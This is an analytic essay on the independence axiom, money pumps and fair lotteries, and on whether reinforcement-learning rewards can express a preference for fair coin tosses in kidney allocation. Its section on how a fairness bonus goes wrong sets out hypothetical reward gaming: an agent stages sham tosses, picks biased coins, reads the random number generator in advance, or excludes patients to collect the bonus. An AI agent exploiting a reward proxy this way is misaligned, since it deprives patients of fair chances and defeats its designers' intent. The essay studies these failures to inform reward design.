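But a mother who says "you had your chance" is appealing to the side of the coin that didn't come up, so she has given up decision-tree consequentialism, the rule of choosing by looking only at what can still happen. The economist Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that anyone who rejects independence has to give up either this rule or another that seems just as sensible.

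### Hammond's derivation

The other rule is dynamic consistency, which requires people to carry out the plan they judged best at the start. As Lotito states it in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, the choices a person finds acceptable when she reaches a decision must be the ones her acceptable plans prescribed.

Take any lotteries A, B and C, and any probability p between 0 and 1.

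1. The decision tree begins with a chance event. With probability 1 − p the agent gets C and has nothing to decide. With probability p she reaches a choice between A and B.
2. Before the event, she can plan to take A or plan to take B. The plans amount to the lotteries pA + (1 − p)C and pB + (1 − p)C. This step uses Reduction, the assumption that only final probabilities matter.
3. Suppose A is better than B. If she reaches the choice, C is no longer possible. By decision-tree consequentialism, she chooses as if the tree had started there, so she takes A.
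4. By dynamic consistency, her best plan must have been to take A. So pA + (1 − p)C is better than pB + (1 − p)C.

If A and B are equally good, either choice is acceptable at step 3, so the two plans are equally good at step 4. The argument holds for any A, B, C and p, so it establishes the independence axiom.

The philosopher Isaac Levi reports that Hammond hoped to settle much of the controversy over axioms like independence by working out what follows from the "almost unquestioned" idea that acts are valued by their consequences. The derivation also assumes that people could face any finite decision tree, and Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, still does not restrict which finite trees to consider.

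For the mother, let p be ½ and let both B and C be giving the treat to Benjamin. On tails Benjamin gets it, and on heads she chooses. Since she is indifferent between the children, either choice is acceptable on heads. So planning to give it to Abigail on heads, which amounts to a fair toss between the children, must be exactly as good as planning to give it to Benjamin whatever happens. She thinks the toss is better, so she has to reject one of the steps.

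Some participants in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment planned in advance to divide the tickets equally a second time, and they seem to reject step 2. If fairness is about each act of dividing, two plans with the same final probabilities can differ in value, and dividing equally again is consistent. But the household with the smaller overall chance might take little comfort in knowing that each division was equal when it was made.

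### Charging for a change of mind

A money pump turns this conflict into a loss. Suppose Abigail would enjoy the treat slightly more than Benjamin would, so giving it to her is slightly better than giving it to him, but a fair toss is better than either. A neighbour makes the mother two offers just as she is about to give Abigail the treat.

- For a penny, he will toss a coin and give the treat to the winner. She prefers a toss, so she pays.
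- If the coin lands tails, he will give the treat to Abigail after all for another penny. Looking only at what can still happen, the mother prefers Abigail, so she pays again.

Abigail gets the treat whichever way the coin lands, so Benjamin never had a chance of getting it. The mother has lost one or two pennies, though Abigail would have got the treat even if the mother had paid nothing.

A mother who foresaw the whole scheme would refuse the first offer. But *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives a version that works even on someone with foresight. In the family's case, the mother has already arranged a fair toss for free. Before the toss, the neighbour offers to make the result final for a penny. If she refuses, she will be free to give the treat to Abigail even if the coin lands tails.

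| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay to make the toss final | Abigail, one penny lost | Benjamin, one penny lost |
| Refuse, and keep to the result | Abigail | Benjamin |
| Refuse, and switch on tails | Abigail | Abigail |

The mother would most like to refuse and keep to the result. But she knows she would want to switch if the coin landed tails, so refusing would amount to giving Abigail the treat outright. She would rather pay a penny for a fair toss than do that, so she pays. However the coin lands, she is a penny worse off than if she had refused and kept to the result.

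Gustafsson assumes that a small enough fee never reverses a strict preference, that people predict their later choices by working backwards from the last one, and that branches they can no longer reach don't affect what they prefer. He also extends the argument to cases where the children's claims are exactly equal. Suppose giving the treat to Abigail costs the mother a tiny sum. She then prefers giving it to Benjamin over giving it to Abigail, but she still prefers a coin toss between them to giving it to Benjamin outright. These preferences have the pattern that the pump exploits. This extension needs further assumptions, including completeness, transitivity and the principle that adding a cost to one branch makes a lottery worse.

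An agent that ignores a past coin toss can leave the people in the lottery worse off. Suppose a hospital ranks options by the sum of the square roots of the patients' expected utilities. It tosses a coin to decide whether Anna gets 4 and Ben gets 0, or the reverse, so each has an expected utility of 2. After the toss, it can switch to a treatment that gives each of them 1.5. If it now applies its formula only to what can still happen, it will switch whichever way the coin lands, because the formula ranks 4 for one patient and 0 for the other as only equal to 1 each. Each patient's expected utility before the toss is therefore 1.5, when it would have been 2 if the hospital had promised not to reconsider.

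### Keeping to the plan

Lotito describes a 1976 example of Hammond's that shows how people can choose when their preferences change over time. Someone would most like to try a drug and stop before it does harm, next prefers never to start, and least wants to become addicted. But once she has started, she will prefer to continue. A naive chooser starts, expecting to stop, and becomes addicted. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and never starts. A resolute chooser starts and then stops as planned.

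The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in 1990. A resolute mother refuses to pay the neighbour and lets Benjamin have the treat on tails. She is dynamically consistent, and she avoids the loss by giving up decision-tree consequentialism. *On The Independence Axiom* relies on this response. Hammond's two rules together imply independence, but an agent can avoid the money pump just by keeping to her plans.

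One comment on that essay describes the case of Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and will take her to town only if he can tell that she will pay him there. Once she is in town, she gains nothing by paying, so a traveller who considers only future outcomes won't pay, and the driver leaves her behind. So even she would choose to become someone who keeps to plans, if she could.

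Gustafsson asks what happens when the coin lands tails. If the mother still prefers, all things considered, to give the treat to Abigail, then she acts against her preference by keeping to the plan. If adopting the plan changed her preference, she has escaped the money pump by abandoning the preferences she was trying to defend. And if adopting the plan made it impossible for her to switch, she had the extra option of binding herself, which the neighbour could charge her for.

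This is a good objection to resolute choice as a general policy, because having planned something is a weak reason to do it once the plan no longer serves any purpose. But Machina's mother has a better reason to give Benjamin the treat on tails, because he has won it fairly and taking it away would wrong him. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* quotes Machina as saying that a risk someone has borne is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", and on his view it still matters to what the agent should do next. So at the moment of choice she wants to give Benjamin the treat, and she doesn't have to act against her preferences.

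Gustafsson agrees that it is rational for her to abide by the result of the toss, but like Broome, he explains this by counting unfairness as part of the outcome. On this account, the money pump fails because she does not want to switch to an unfair outcome, and she never violated independence.

If a coordinator with Allais preferences finds that she no longer wants the riskier plan, she has less justification for sticking to it, because no one has won a claim to it.

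Machina's approach also requires an agent to remember past lotteries, since the right choice between Abigail and Benjamin depends on whether a toss has taken place and who won. Someone who arrives after the toss and sees only a treat and two children doesn't have enough information to decide fairly.

### Planning around later preferences

A sophisticated mother takes her later preferences as given. She expects to switch on tails, so she pays the penny to make the toss final. She acts on her preferences at every point and never breaks a plan, but she pays for a fair toss she could have had for free.

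The first version of *On The Independence Axiom* presented sophisticated choice as another way to avoid money pumps. Elliott Thornley objected that, on the usual definition, someone who pays for what she could have kept for free has been pumped. The essay now includes a note that accepts this objection and concludes that only resolute choosers are safe from money pumps.

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld has defended the sophisticated response. If the mother knows she would switch on tails, the plan of keeping to the result for free isn't really available to her, so she hasn't wasted anything. This argument has some merit, since a person who can't trust herself with biscuits may be wise to buy a tin with a lock. But *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* replies that the better plan is unavailable only because she insists on following her latest preference, and that habit needs a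 defence.

Foresight also has odd implications when the mother can toss the coin repeatedly. If there is time for five tosses before bedtime, she can work out that she would use them all and that only the fifth would decide the outcome, so she might as well wait until bedtime and toss once. If there is no last toss, she can't reason backwards because she has no starting point.

She could instead accept independence. She would then be safe from money pumps, but she would have to give up the judgement Diamond wanted to defend, unless she counts fairness as part of the outcome.

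### Whether the pump settles anything

Being exploited is a sign of irrationality only if it leaves someone worse off, judged by what she wants. Johanna Thoma argues in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* that money pump arguments can't establish the independence axiom, because they rely on different standards at different steps.

Suppose the mother's ends include the lotteries still open to her. On tails, giving the treat to Abigail is best by that standard, so she is right to switch. Switching spoils the fair toss she wanted earlier, but that toss is over, and neglecting a past end isn't irrational. Suppose instead that her ends include the lottery she faced at the start, along with the risks that have since passed. Then she should let Benjamin have the treat, and she doesn't need to pay the neighbour. Hammond's argument requires her to choose by what is still open and also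 to end up with the lottery she preferred at the start. Each requirement makes sense on one view of her ends, but neither view supports both. If she has ends of both kinds, she may have to compromise between them, but she still has no reason to change her preferences to remove the conflict.

If the mother's ends include only outcomes, losing the penny is a real mistake, because she is worse off however the coin lands. But then her preferences about lotteries are only ways of pursuing good outcomes, and Thoma thinks a wide range of such preferences is rational. If the Cookie Monster wants only cookies, for example, it seems reasonable for it either to keep 40 cookies or to give them up for an even chance of winning 100. So the mother can rationally act against one of her preferences about lotteries, by refusing to pay or to switch. She then avoids the loss without having to accept independence.

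The freedom Thoma allows agents in their attitudes to risk does more to justify the Cookie Monster's preference than the mother's. The Cookie Monster can prefer a safer option because he thinks it is the best way to get cookies, but the mother can't prefer a coin toss as the best way to get the treat to a child, since one child gets it whether or not she tosses the coin. Unless fairness is part of the outcome, she must value the lottery itself.

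Thoma points out a drawback of valuing lotteries for themselves. Suppose you toss a coin to decide which of two friends gets some candy, and you can add more candy for free, but only if the friend on your left wins. You might decline because the extra candy would make their prospects unequal. Declining violates state dominance, yet it may serve you best if equal prospects are among your ends. This shouldn't surprise Diamond's supporters, who have already accepted violations of dominance. But it means they can hardly use a money pump against anyone else, since almost any pattern of choices could serve some end about lotteries.

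### The couple who might move to California

Garrabrant offers a case in which independence fails without a coin toss. Alice and Bob are married and must decide where to live for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But Bob has an 80 percent chance of a job offer in California, which he would like much more than either city and which Alice would like about as much as Boston. They will go if he gets the offer. Otherwise they plan to move to Atlanta, because Bob already does so well in the 80 percent of cases where he gets it.

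Suppose Alice's utilities are 1 for Atlanta and 0.4 each for Boston and California, and Bob's are 0.2 for Atlanta, 0.6 for Boston and 1 for California (the numbers are invented). The couple ranks options by multiplying their expected utilities, as in Garrabrant's geometric formula with equal weights.

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Boston | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
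| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.437 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.368 |

Boston beats Atlanta, but adding the same chance of California to both reverses the order, which violates independence.

An exploiter could wait until the offer falls through and then charge the couple a penny to swap Atlanta for Boston. A couple that considered only the remaining possibilities would pay, but Garrabrant's couple refuses because they are updateless. They follow the policy that was best before they learned anything, and they still give weight to possibilities that have since been ruled out. They also have no reason to pay in advance for a binding promise, since they know they won't want to switch.

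Updateless choosers, unlike resolute ones, can keep to a plan they never actually made. Suppose Bob had already accepted the job when its funding disappeared, and they had never discussed Atlanta or Boston. If they were updateless, they would ask what they would have chosen had they thought about it earlier, and move to Atlanta. Generalizing from such cases, Garrabrant says in a comment quoted in *On The Independence Axiom* that every argument for expected utility he knows of assumes that after an observation "you stop caring about the possible worlds where that observation went differently".

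Some readers replied that this isn't a preference. They said that after the bad news Bob still wants to live in Boston, and he goes to Atlanta because breaking the agreement would upset Alice. They saw a marriage as a contract between two people with ordinary preferences. Garrabrant asked why Bob can have preferences if the couple can't. His theory also treats one person's competing desires like those of two people, so readers who make this objection would have to explain how a single person differs from a couple.

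Another reply is that the couple could do better with insurance. If the job falls through, they could move to Boston and Bob could compensate Alice, which might leave both of them happier than under their original plan. Garrabrant agrees that they should maximize a sum of utilities if they can transfer utility freely at a fixed rate. He chose a lifelong move for his example because no payment seems able to make up for it.

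A third reader suggested including the job offer in the description of the outcome, so that living in Boston after losing a chance of California differs from living in Boston when there was never any chance. This restores independence, but the outcome would have to include how likely California was, even though it didn't happen, and not just whether there was a chance. With the numbers above, the couple prefers Atlanta only if the chance of California was more than about 8 percent.

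That threshold also raises the problem of when to begin. A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* objects that resolute choice depends on a special moment at which the agent fixes its strategy. A life, unlike a game, has no obvious first move. Suppose that before Bob applied for the job, his chance of getting it was only 5 percent. The best policy if the job falls through is Boston when judged from that point, but Atlanta when judged from a week before the decision. An updateless couple needs a reason to start from one date rather than the other, much as Diamond's supporters need to say whether the lottery of birth counts.

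In the most important reply, another commenter points out that an updateless agent can obey independence when it ranks whole policies, even if its behaviour at a single point looks like a violation. The couple violates independence even when ranking whole policies, because they multiply their expected utilities. With no chance of California, a coin toss between Atlanta and Boston gives Alice an expected utility of 0.7 and Bob 0.4, and the product, 0.28, is higher than for either city alone. An equally updateless couple that added their expected utilities would choose the same city whatever the chance of California.

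## What an expected-reward maximizer can and cannot express about fair chances

An agent that maximizes expected return never gains by choosing randomly between two options. If a hospital trains such an agent to allocate kidneys, no choice of rewards will make it prefer tossing a coin between Anna and Ben to both giving the kidney to Anna and giving it to Ben, as long as the toss happens inside the agent and leaves no trace in its history. The hospital can make the agent prefer a toss only by recording the toss in that history and rewarding it.

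### Mixing two policies

Write expected return, by which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) ranks lotteries over trajectories, as

J = Σ P(h)G(h),

where P(h) is the probability of history h under the policy and G(h) is its return.

Suppose the agent has two policies. Before its first step it draws a private random number, then follows policy 1 with probability p and policy 2 otherwise. Each history now has probability pP₁(h) + (1 − p)P₂(h), so the expected return of the mixture is

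Σ [pP₁(h) + (1 − p)P₂(h)]G(h) = pJ₁ + (1 − p)J₂.

If J₁ and J₂ are equal, the mixture has the same expected return as each of them, whatever p is.

With a reward of 1 for giving the kidney to either patient, the hospital's options are:

| Policy | Anna's chance | Ben's chance | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give it to Anna | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Always give it to Ben | 0% | 100% | 1 |
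| Toss a private coin | 50% | 50% | 1 |

Changing the rewards for the two gifts can't make the toss better than both. If a gift to Anna earns x and a gift to Ben earns y, the toss has an expected return of (x + y)/2, which can't be larger than both x and y.

Letting the reward depend on the whole history does not help either. Only two histories are possible, one in which the agent gives the kidney to Anna and one in which it gives the kidney to Ben. If the private coin lands heads, the history is the same as if the agent had given the kidney to Anna directly, so every function of histories assigns the same number in both cases. Splitting that number into step rewards, as *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) does, leaves the total unchanged.

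The hospital might instead ask only that Ben have at least a 50 percent chance, and not care how much higher it is. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* proves that no function from trajectories to numbers can express a threshold like this. If a trajectory's value gives the agent a reason to produce it half the time, the agent has the same reason to produce it every time. The threshold also violates independence. Under it, giving Ben the kidney for certain and giving him a 50 percent chance are equally good. But if the hospital mixes each option half and half with giving him no chance, his chances become 50 and 25 percent, and only the first meets the threshold.

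Because goals like this break the axioms, the same paper asks whether we would gain much from more expressive ways of specifying goals. Someone who agrees with Diamond would clearly say yes, since he meant his example as a reason to give up independence.

### Why the agent never needs to randomize

A Markov decision process consists of an environment, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, and a Markov reward. If there are finitely many states and actions and the agent discounts future rewards, at least one optimal policy is deterministic, meaning that it never randomizes.

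*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) proves that some optimal policy depends only on the current state, provided that the past doesn't affect how the agent ranks what comes next and that every policy has a well-defined value. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. An agent that randomizes in state s gets an average of these values, which can't exceed the largest of them. The agent can therefore take an action with the largest Q in every state without reducing its expected return.

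So a coin toss can be one of several optimal policies, but it can't be the only one. When it is optimal, so are giving the kidney directly to either person and holding a lottery with 99:1 odds, and accidents of training will determine which policy the agent learns. If the reward also reflects the extra day that Anna would live, the only optimal policy is to always give her the kidney.

Deterministic behaviour is much easier to reward. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that a designer can obtain any deterministic policy that depends only on the state by assigning a reward of 1 to the action the policy prescribes and −1 to every other action. This method doesn't work for a private coin toss, because no single action amounts to giving Anna the kidney half the time. It is also a crude way to specify a goal, because giving the kidney to the wrong patient receives the same −1 as throwing it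 away.

An agent with no memory is an apparent exception. Suppose a hospital with a North ward and a South ward receives one kidney this week and another next week, and the return is 1 if each ward gets a kidney and 0 otherwise. The agent has to use the same rule in both weeks, so without randomizing it sends both kidneys to the same ward and gets 0. If it tosses a coin each week, its expected return is ½, because the two separate tosses can send the kidneys to different wards.

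But an agent that remembers the first week can give the second kidney to the other ward and get a reward of 1 every time, so randomizing helps only an agent that can't remember. With a hundred kidneys and a reward for an exactly even split, tossing a fair coin for each kidney succeeds only about 8 percent of the time, while strict alternation always succeeds. A designer who rewards equal shares in the hope of getting fair lotteries will therefore get an agent that fills a quota instead.

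### What a Markov reward requires

The further axiom that a Markov reward requires, beyond the von Neumann–Morgenstern four, is what Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference.

Let t be a transition, meaning one observation and one action, and let t·A be the lottery A with t added at the start of every history. Each transition has a discount γ, between 0 and 1, which may differ from one transition to another. The condition is that, for all lotteries A and B and every transition t, these two mixtures are equally good:

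- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ), and B with probability γ/(1 + γ)
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ), and A with probability γ/(1 + γ).

This is easier to understand in terms of utility. If u satisfies the four axioms, the condition becomes

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ[u(A) − u(B)].

Adding t at the start multiplies the difference in value between A and B by γ. For example, suppose γ is 1 and t is an hour's wait. If two histories are equally likely, it makes no difference which one the wait delays, even if one is much better than the other.

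Bowling and colleagues' Markov Reward Theorem says that a ranking satisfies the four axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if there is an expected utility function u that represents it, with a value of 0 for the empty history, and a Markov reward r such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The equation follows from the condition if we let B be the empty history. Then u(t·A) − u(t) = γ(t)u(A), and u(t) is the reward for the transition. The ranking determines the rewards except for their unit, and an efficient algorithm can calculate them from the ranking.

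Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached similar results a year earlier. Their first condition, memorylessness, requires the ranking of what follows a state to be the same however the agent got there. Together with the four axioms, this gives the same equation, except that the multiplier on future utility can be any positive number, including numbers above 1. To get a plain sum of rewards, they need a stronger condition, additivity. It applies to two mixtures that each contain, with the same probability, a lottery that starts after a particular trajectory. Replacing that trajectory in both mixtures with another that ends in the same state must not change which mixture is better. Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the four axioms, additivity is equivalent to temporal γ-indifference with γ equal to 1 throughout.

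Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also consider a condition under which only the starting and final states matter. They think it suits chess and tennis but not gymnastics or diving, where judges score how the athlete performs. Like those judges, a hospital that cares about fair procedure considers how an outcome is reached.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found goals that no Markov reward can express. A goal, for them, can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories, and they prove that there are inexpressible goals of each kind. In their main example, a policy is acceptable only if it takes different actions in two states. The two wards give a case like this. The acceptable policies are North then South, and South then North. Let n₁ and s₁ be the rewards for choosing North and South in the first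 week, and n₂ and s₂ the rewards in the second. Then

(n₁ + s₂) + (s₁ + n₂) = (n₁ + n₂) + (s₁ + s₂).

The left side adds up the returns of the acceptable policies, and the right side adds up those of the unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger, but the two sides are always equal.

Goals that no Markov reward can express are common. Abel and colleagues randomly sampled sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed by any Markov reward. The share of sets that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

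The goal for the wards is compatible with all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. An agent can pursue it by maximizing expected utility, with utility 1 for every history in which each ward gets a kidney and 0 for the rest. The goal violates temporal γ-indifference because the first week's choice determines which choice is better in the second. The hospital can fix this by including the first week's recipient in the second week's state.

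No assignment of utilities to histories can represent Diamond's preference, because ranking a private toss strictly above both gifts violates independence. The hospital therefore can't solve the problem by giving the agent a better memory of who got what. Abel and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case, since they consider only deterministic policies.

Their other example concerns a state that the agent never reaches. A designer wants the agent to take a particular action there, but two policies that differ only in that state produce the same lottery over histories. Bowling and colleagues assume that such policies are equally good. A hospital would reject this assumption if it judged doctors partly by whether they would toss a coin in a tie that never comes up. That may be a reasonable way to judge a doctor's character, but no reward based on what happens can express it.

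### Putting the toss on record

A third action could let the agent toss a fair coin. The toss moves the environment to a state in which either Anna or Ben has won, and the agent then hands over the kidney. If a gift to either patient earns 1 and the toss earns a bonus b, then, ignoring discounting, a direct gift has a return of 1 and the toss has a return of 1 + b, so the agent strictly prefers to toss.

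This ranking satisfies independence because the toss is part of the history. "Anna got the kidney by coin toss" and "the agent gave Anna the kidney without a toss" are different histories, so the designer can assign them different utilities. Broome redescribed the outcomes in the same way.

The bonus has the same effect as the doctor's penalty for unfairness. If Anna gains 1 from the kidney and Ben gains g, a bonus of 0.1 again favours an honest toss whenever g is above 0.8.

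The agent doesn't have to observe everything that affects its reward. In one version of Bowling and colleagues' theorem, the preferences belong to a designer, who may observe things that the agent does not. So the hospital could base the bonus on a log from its random number generator. But if the log shows only who received the kidney, the designer can't distinguish a toss from a direct gift, so the reward must be the same for both.

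### How the bonus goes wrong

Rewarding an agent for tossing a coin doesn't guarantee that it will respect the result. Suppose g is 0.85, so the hospital wants a toss. The agent can give the kidney directly to Anna, for a return of 1. It can also toss the coin and give the kidney to the winner, or hold a sham toss and give the kidney to Anna whatever the coin shows.

| Reward rule | Honest toss | Sham toss |
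|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for tossing | 1.025 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 only if the winner gets the kidney | 1.025 | 1.05 |
| The same, with a penalty of 0.2 if the loser gets it | 1.025 | 0.95 |

A bonus for giving the kidney to the winner isn't enough to make the agent follow the toss. If Ben wins, the agent still gives the kidney to Anna, because 0.85 + 0.1 is less than 1. With the penalty, an honest toss has the highest expected reward. This rule works only if the state includes the winner, as it must for Machina's mother. If the state leaves the winner out, her preference violates memorylessness even though it satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

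Suppose g is 0.95 and the agent can choose the coin's bias, earning the bonus for any toss whose result it respects. A fair coin then has an expected return of 1.075, while one that lands in Anna's favour 99 percent of the time has an expected return of 1.0995. The agent will therefore choose the coin most biased toward Anna that still counts as a toss.

The designer could give the agent a bonus that depends on the coin's bias, such as 0.4q(1 − q), where q is Anna's chance. The bonus is 0.1 for a fair coin and falls to zero as q approaches 0 or 1. But the agent would still choose a coin with q = 0.5625, because Anna gains slightly more from the kidney. A designer who thinks such a small difference shouldn't affect anyone's chances should give the bonus only for a fair coin.

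A fair coin is no use if the agent can predict how it will land. Suppose again that g = 0.85 and the penalty is in place, but the agent can read the random number generator's next result. When Anna is going to win, the agent tosses and earns 1.1. When Ben is going to win, it skips the toss and gives Anna the kidney for 1. It earns 1.05 on average, more than it would by tossing honestly. Every toss in the log is fair and the agent respected every result, but Ben had no chance of getting the kidney. The designer therefore needs to record whether the agent committed to the toss before it could know the result.

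The record must also include who took part. Suppose Anna, Ben and a third patient have equal claims to a kidney. If the agent gets a bonus for any fair toss, it gets the same bonus for leaving out the third patient as for a draw among all three. It would even get the bonus for a toss between Anna and someone whose body would reject the kidney. To prevent this, the reward has to depend on who had a claim, and determining that is often the hardest part of the decision.

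Repeated tosses cause a different failure. Suppose a toss isn't binding, so the kidney is still available afterwards, and the state doesn't record that a toss took place. Giving the kidney away now has a return of 1. Let b be the bonus for a toss and δ the discount for the time it takes. Tossing once and then giving the kidney away has a return of b + δ. If this is less than 1, the agent never tosses. If it is more than 1, the agent tosses, returns to the same state, and tosses again for the same reason. With b = 0.1 and δ = 0.95, one toss followed by a gift has a return of 1.05, while tossing forever has a return of 0.1/(1 − 0.95) = 2. No bonus makes exactly one toss the best policy. The mother whose ice cream kept melting had a similar problem, but this agent keeps tossing even if the loser doesn't complain.

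Abel and Ho describe the same mistake with the example of a runner who rewards herself for improving on yesterday's time but doesn't penalize herself for getting slower. She does best by repeatedly slowing down and then improving. The standard remedy, which Andrew Ng and two colleagues proposed in 1999, is to make the extra reward equal to the difference between numbers assigned to successive states, so that leaving a state and returning to it adds nothing overall. This remedy is wrong for the hospital because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so it can't make a toss better than a direct gift. The hospital wants fairness to be part of the goal itself, and for that it needs the state to record that a toss for this kidney has already taken place.

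One way to keep such notes is a reward machine, which *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* includes in its comparison. A reward machine has a finite set of internal states, moves between them as events occur, and uses a different reward function for each move. For the kidney it could have four states: no toss yet, Anna has won, Ben has won, and kidney given. It would give the bonus only if the agent tosses exactly once and the winner gets the kidney. It would have to reset for each new kidney, but not if someone enters the same kidney into the system twice.

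The designer could avoid choosing what to record by recording everything. But Bowling and colleagues warn that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute a reward based on the complete history, and Abel and colleagues note that such rewards become harder to learn as histories get longer. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) begins with preferences that depend on the full history and then reduces the history to a smaller state. The hospital likewise has to decide beforehand which facts about a lottery matter.

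Even a careful record may not work in every environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a goal can have a suitable Markov reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. For instance, a bonus that gets an agent to make one honest toss in one hospital could fail in another where the agent can look up the random numbers in advance.

### Recorded procedures and actual chances

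Suppose the hospital solves all these problems. The record shows the coin's bias, the bonus is 0.4q(1 − q), the agent respects every result, and both patients would gain 1. The agent can still use private randomness to choose which recorded procedure to follow.

| Procedure | Anna's overall chance | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a recorded fair coin | 50% | 1.1 |
| Choose privately between recorded coins with 90:10 and 10:90 odds | 50% | 1.036 |
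| Choose privately between direct gifts | 50% | 1 |

Anna and Ben each have a half chance under all three procedures. An ex ante formula that depends only on their chances ranks the three equally, but the agent has a clear order of preference among them.

The reward therefore expresses a preference for certain recorded procedures, not for how a policy distributes chances among people. It can depend nonlinearly on a bias written in the record. But expected reward is still linear in the agent's probabilities of producing each record, and the agent's private randomness affects only those probabilities.

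Whether this is a serious limitation depends on why fair chances matter. Someone who values a toss because everyone can see that nobody cheated has reason to prefer the recorded fair coin, as does the mother who tosses her coin in front of the children. If Ben's chance matters whether or not anyone knows about it, the recorded toss is only a proxy for that chance. It seems a good proxy for a real hospital, because a patient who loses has no reason to trust a private toss that nobody can check. But the agent has an incentive to exploit this proxy, so the hospital would have to keep checking that a recorded toss gave both patients a chance.

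### Whether recent work removes the limit

Giving up continuity instead of independence doesn't help. Shakerinava and colleagues find that optimal policies keep many convenient properties when the reward is a ranked list of numbers, where each entry matters only if the earlier ones tie. A hospital could then put medical benefit first and fairness second. But each entry is still an average, so an unrecorded toss between two equally good gifts ties with both gifts in every entry. If the toss is recorded, the fairness entry can reward it, but the agent would toss the coin only when the expected benefits were exactly equal, and not if Anna would live even a day longer. Most people who favour the toss would think this gives fairness too little weight.

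Preferences that depend on the full history can express more. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* lets the rules for combining present with future, and for combining the possible next states, vary with what has happened so far. One of its axioms requires the decision-maker to agree with her later self once she knows the next state. A mother who remembers the toss can satisfy this axiom, because on tails she still wants Benjamin to have the treat. But her later choices can depend on the toss only if the history includes it.

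In September 2026, Abel and Ho still presented the Markov Reward Theorem and the earlier counterexamples as the main results on what rewards can express. They considered it an open question which other axioms for goals might be reasonable.

The training bonus for randomness, which Pitis tried to reconcile with independence, can make a private toss between Anna and Ben strictly better than giving the kidney to either outright. But the bonus rewards variety in actions, regardless of the patients' claims. Suppose the agent can send the kidney to Anna by either of two lifts and to Ben by only one. If all three actions earn the same reward, the bonus is largest when each has a probability of one third, which gives Anna twice Ben's chance. The agent also gets the bonus for randomizing between Anna's two lifts, where fairness isn't at stake. To give weight to the patients' chances, the training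 objective has to depend on the probabilities of what happens to them.

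## Training objectives that depend on the whole distribution of outcomes

The simplest way to make a training objective depend on Ben's chance of a kidney is to set a minimum for that chance. Other objectives score how evenly a policy spreads expected benefits among people, or how risky its total return is. None of these objectives is linear in probabilities. Only some can favour a private coin toss, and most are harder to train on than expected return.

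### A minimum chance for each patient

Suppose the hospital tells the agent to maximize expected medical benefit, provided that Anna and Ben each have at least a 40 percent chance of getting the kidney. Engineers call this a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximizes one expected return while keeping others within limits. Here the limits apply to two returns, one for each patient. Each return is 1 if that patient gets the kidney and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the patient's chance of getting it.

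Always giving the kidney to Anna breaks the rule, and so does always giving it to Ben, but an even mixture of the two policies satisfies it. If the hospital ranks every permitted policy above every forbidden one, it ranks the mixture above either policy alone. This is Diamond's ranking, and it violates betweenness and independence.

Bowling and colleagues give an example with no people in it. An agent chooses L or R twice and must maximize a base reward while keeping the expected value of a second reward at zero or above. The following invented numbers fit their example:

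| History | Base reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 4 | −1 |
| RL | 2 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

A lottery with even chances of RL and RR has an expected second reward of 0, so it is permitted. LL is forbidden, so the lottery is better than LL. But if the agent mixes each option half and half with RR, both mixtures are permitted, and the one with LL has the higher base reward, 2 against 0.5, so the preference reverses, which violates independence.

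Limits like these also violate continuity. Bowling and colleagues are right about this, although their example counts RR as forbidden, which contradicts their first example. Suppose Anna would gain 1 from the kidney and Ben 0.5. A lottery with 60:40 odds in Anna's favour is permitted and has an expected benefit of 0.8, so it is better than a fair toss, which has 0.75. Continuity requires some mixture of the 60:40 lottery and a direct gift to Anna to be exactly as good as the toss. But adding any chance of the gift leaves Ben with less than a 40 percent chance of the kidney, which is forbidden and therefore worse than the toss. Without the gift, the lottery is better than the toss, so no mixture is exactly as good.

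This jump is hard to justify morally. A 39.9 percent chance for Ben counts as a violation just as no chance does, and raising his chance above 40 percent adds nothing to the agent's score. The agent will therefore choose 60:40 odds whenever Anna would gain more than Ben, even if the difference is one day of life. It will also give Ben his 40 percent when he would hardly benefit, unless the designer makes the limit depend on the strength of his claim.

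To train such an agent, the designer can add a bonus for giving the kidney to Ben. If Ben would gain 0.8, the agent always chooses Anna when the bonus is below 0.2 and Ben when it is above 0.2. At exactly 0.2 every lottery is equally good, so no fixed bonus makes 60:40 the only best policy. Bowling and colleagues credit Csaba Szepesvári with showing that designers generally can't turn constrained problems into ordinary ones by combining the rewards.

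But the bonus can change during training. If it rises by 0.4 of a small step whenever the agent chooses Anna and falls by 0.6 of a step whenever the agent chooses Ben, the bonus will hover around 0.2. The rises and falls can balance only if Anna gets the kidney six times in ten.

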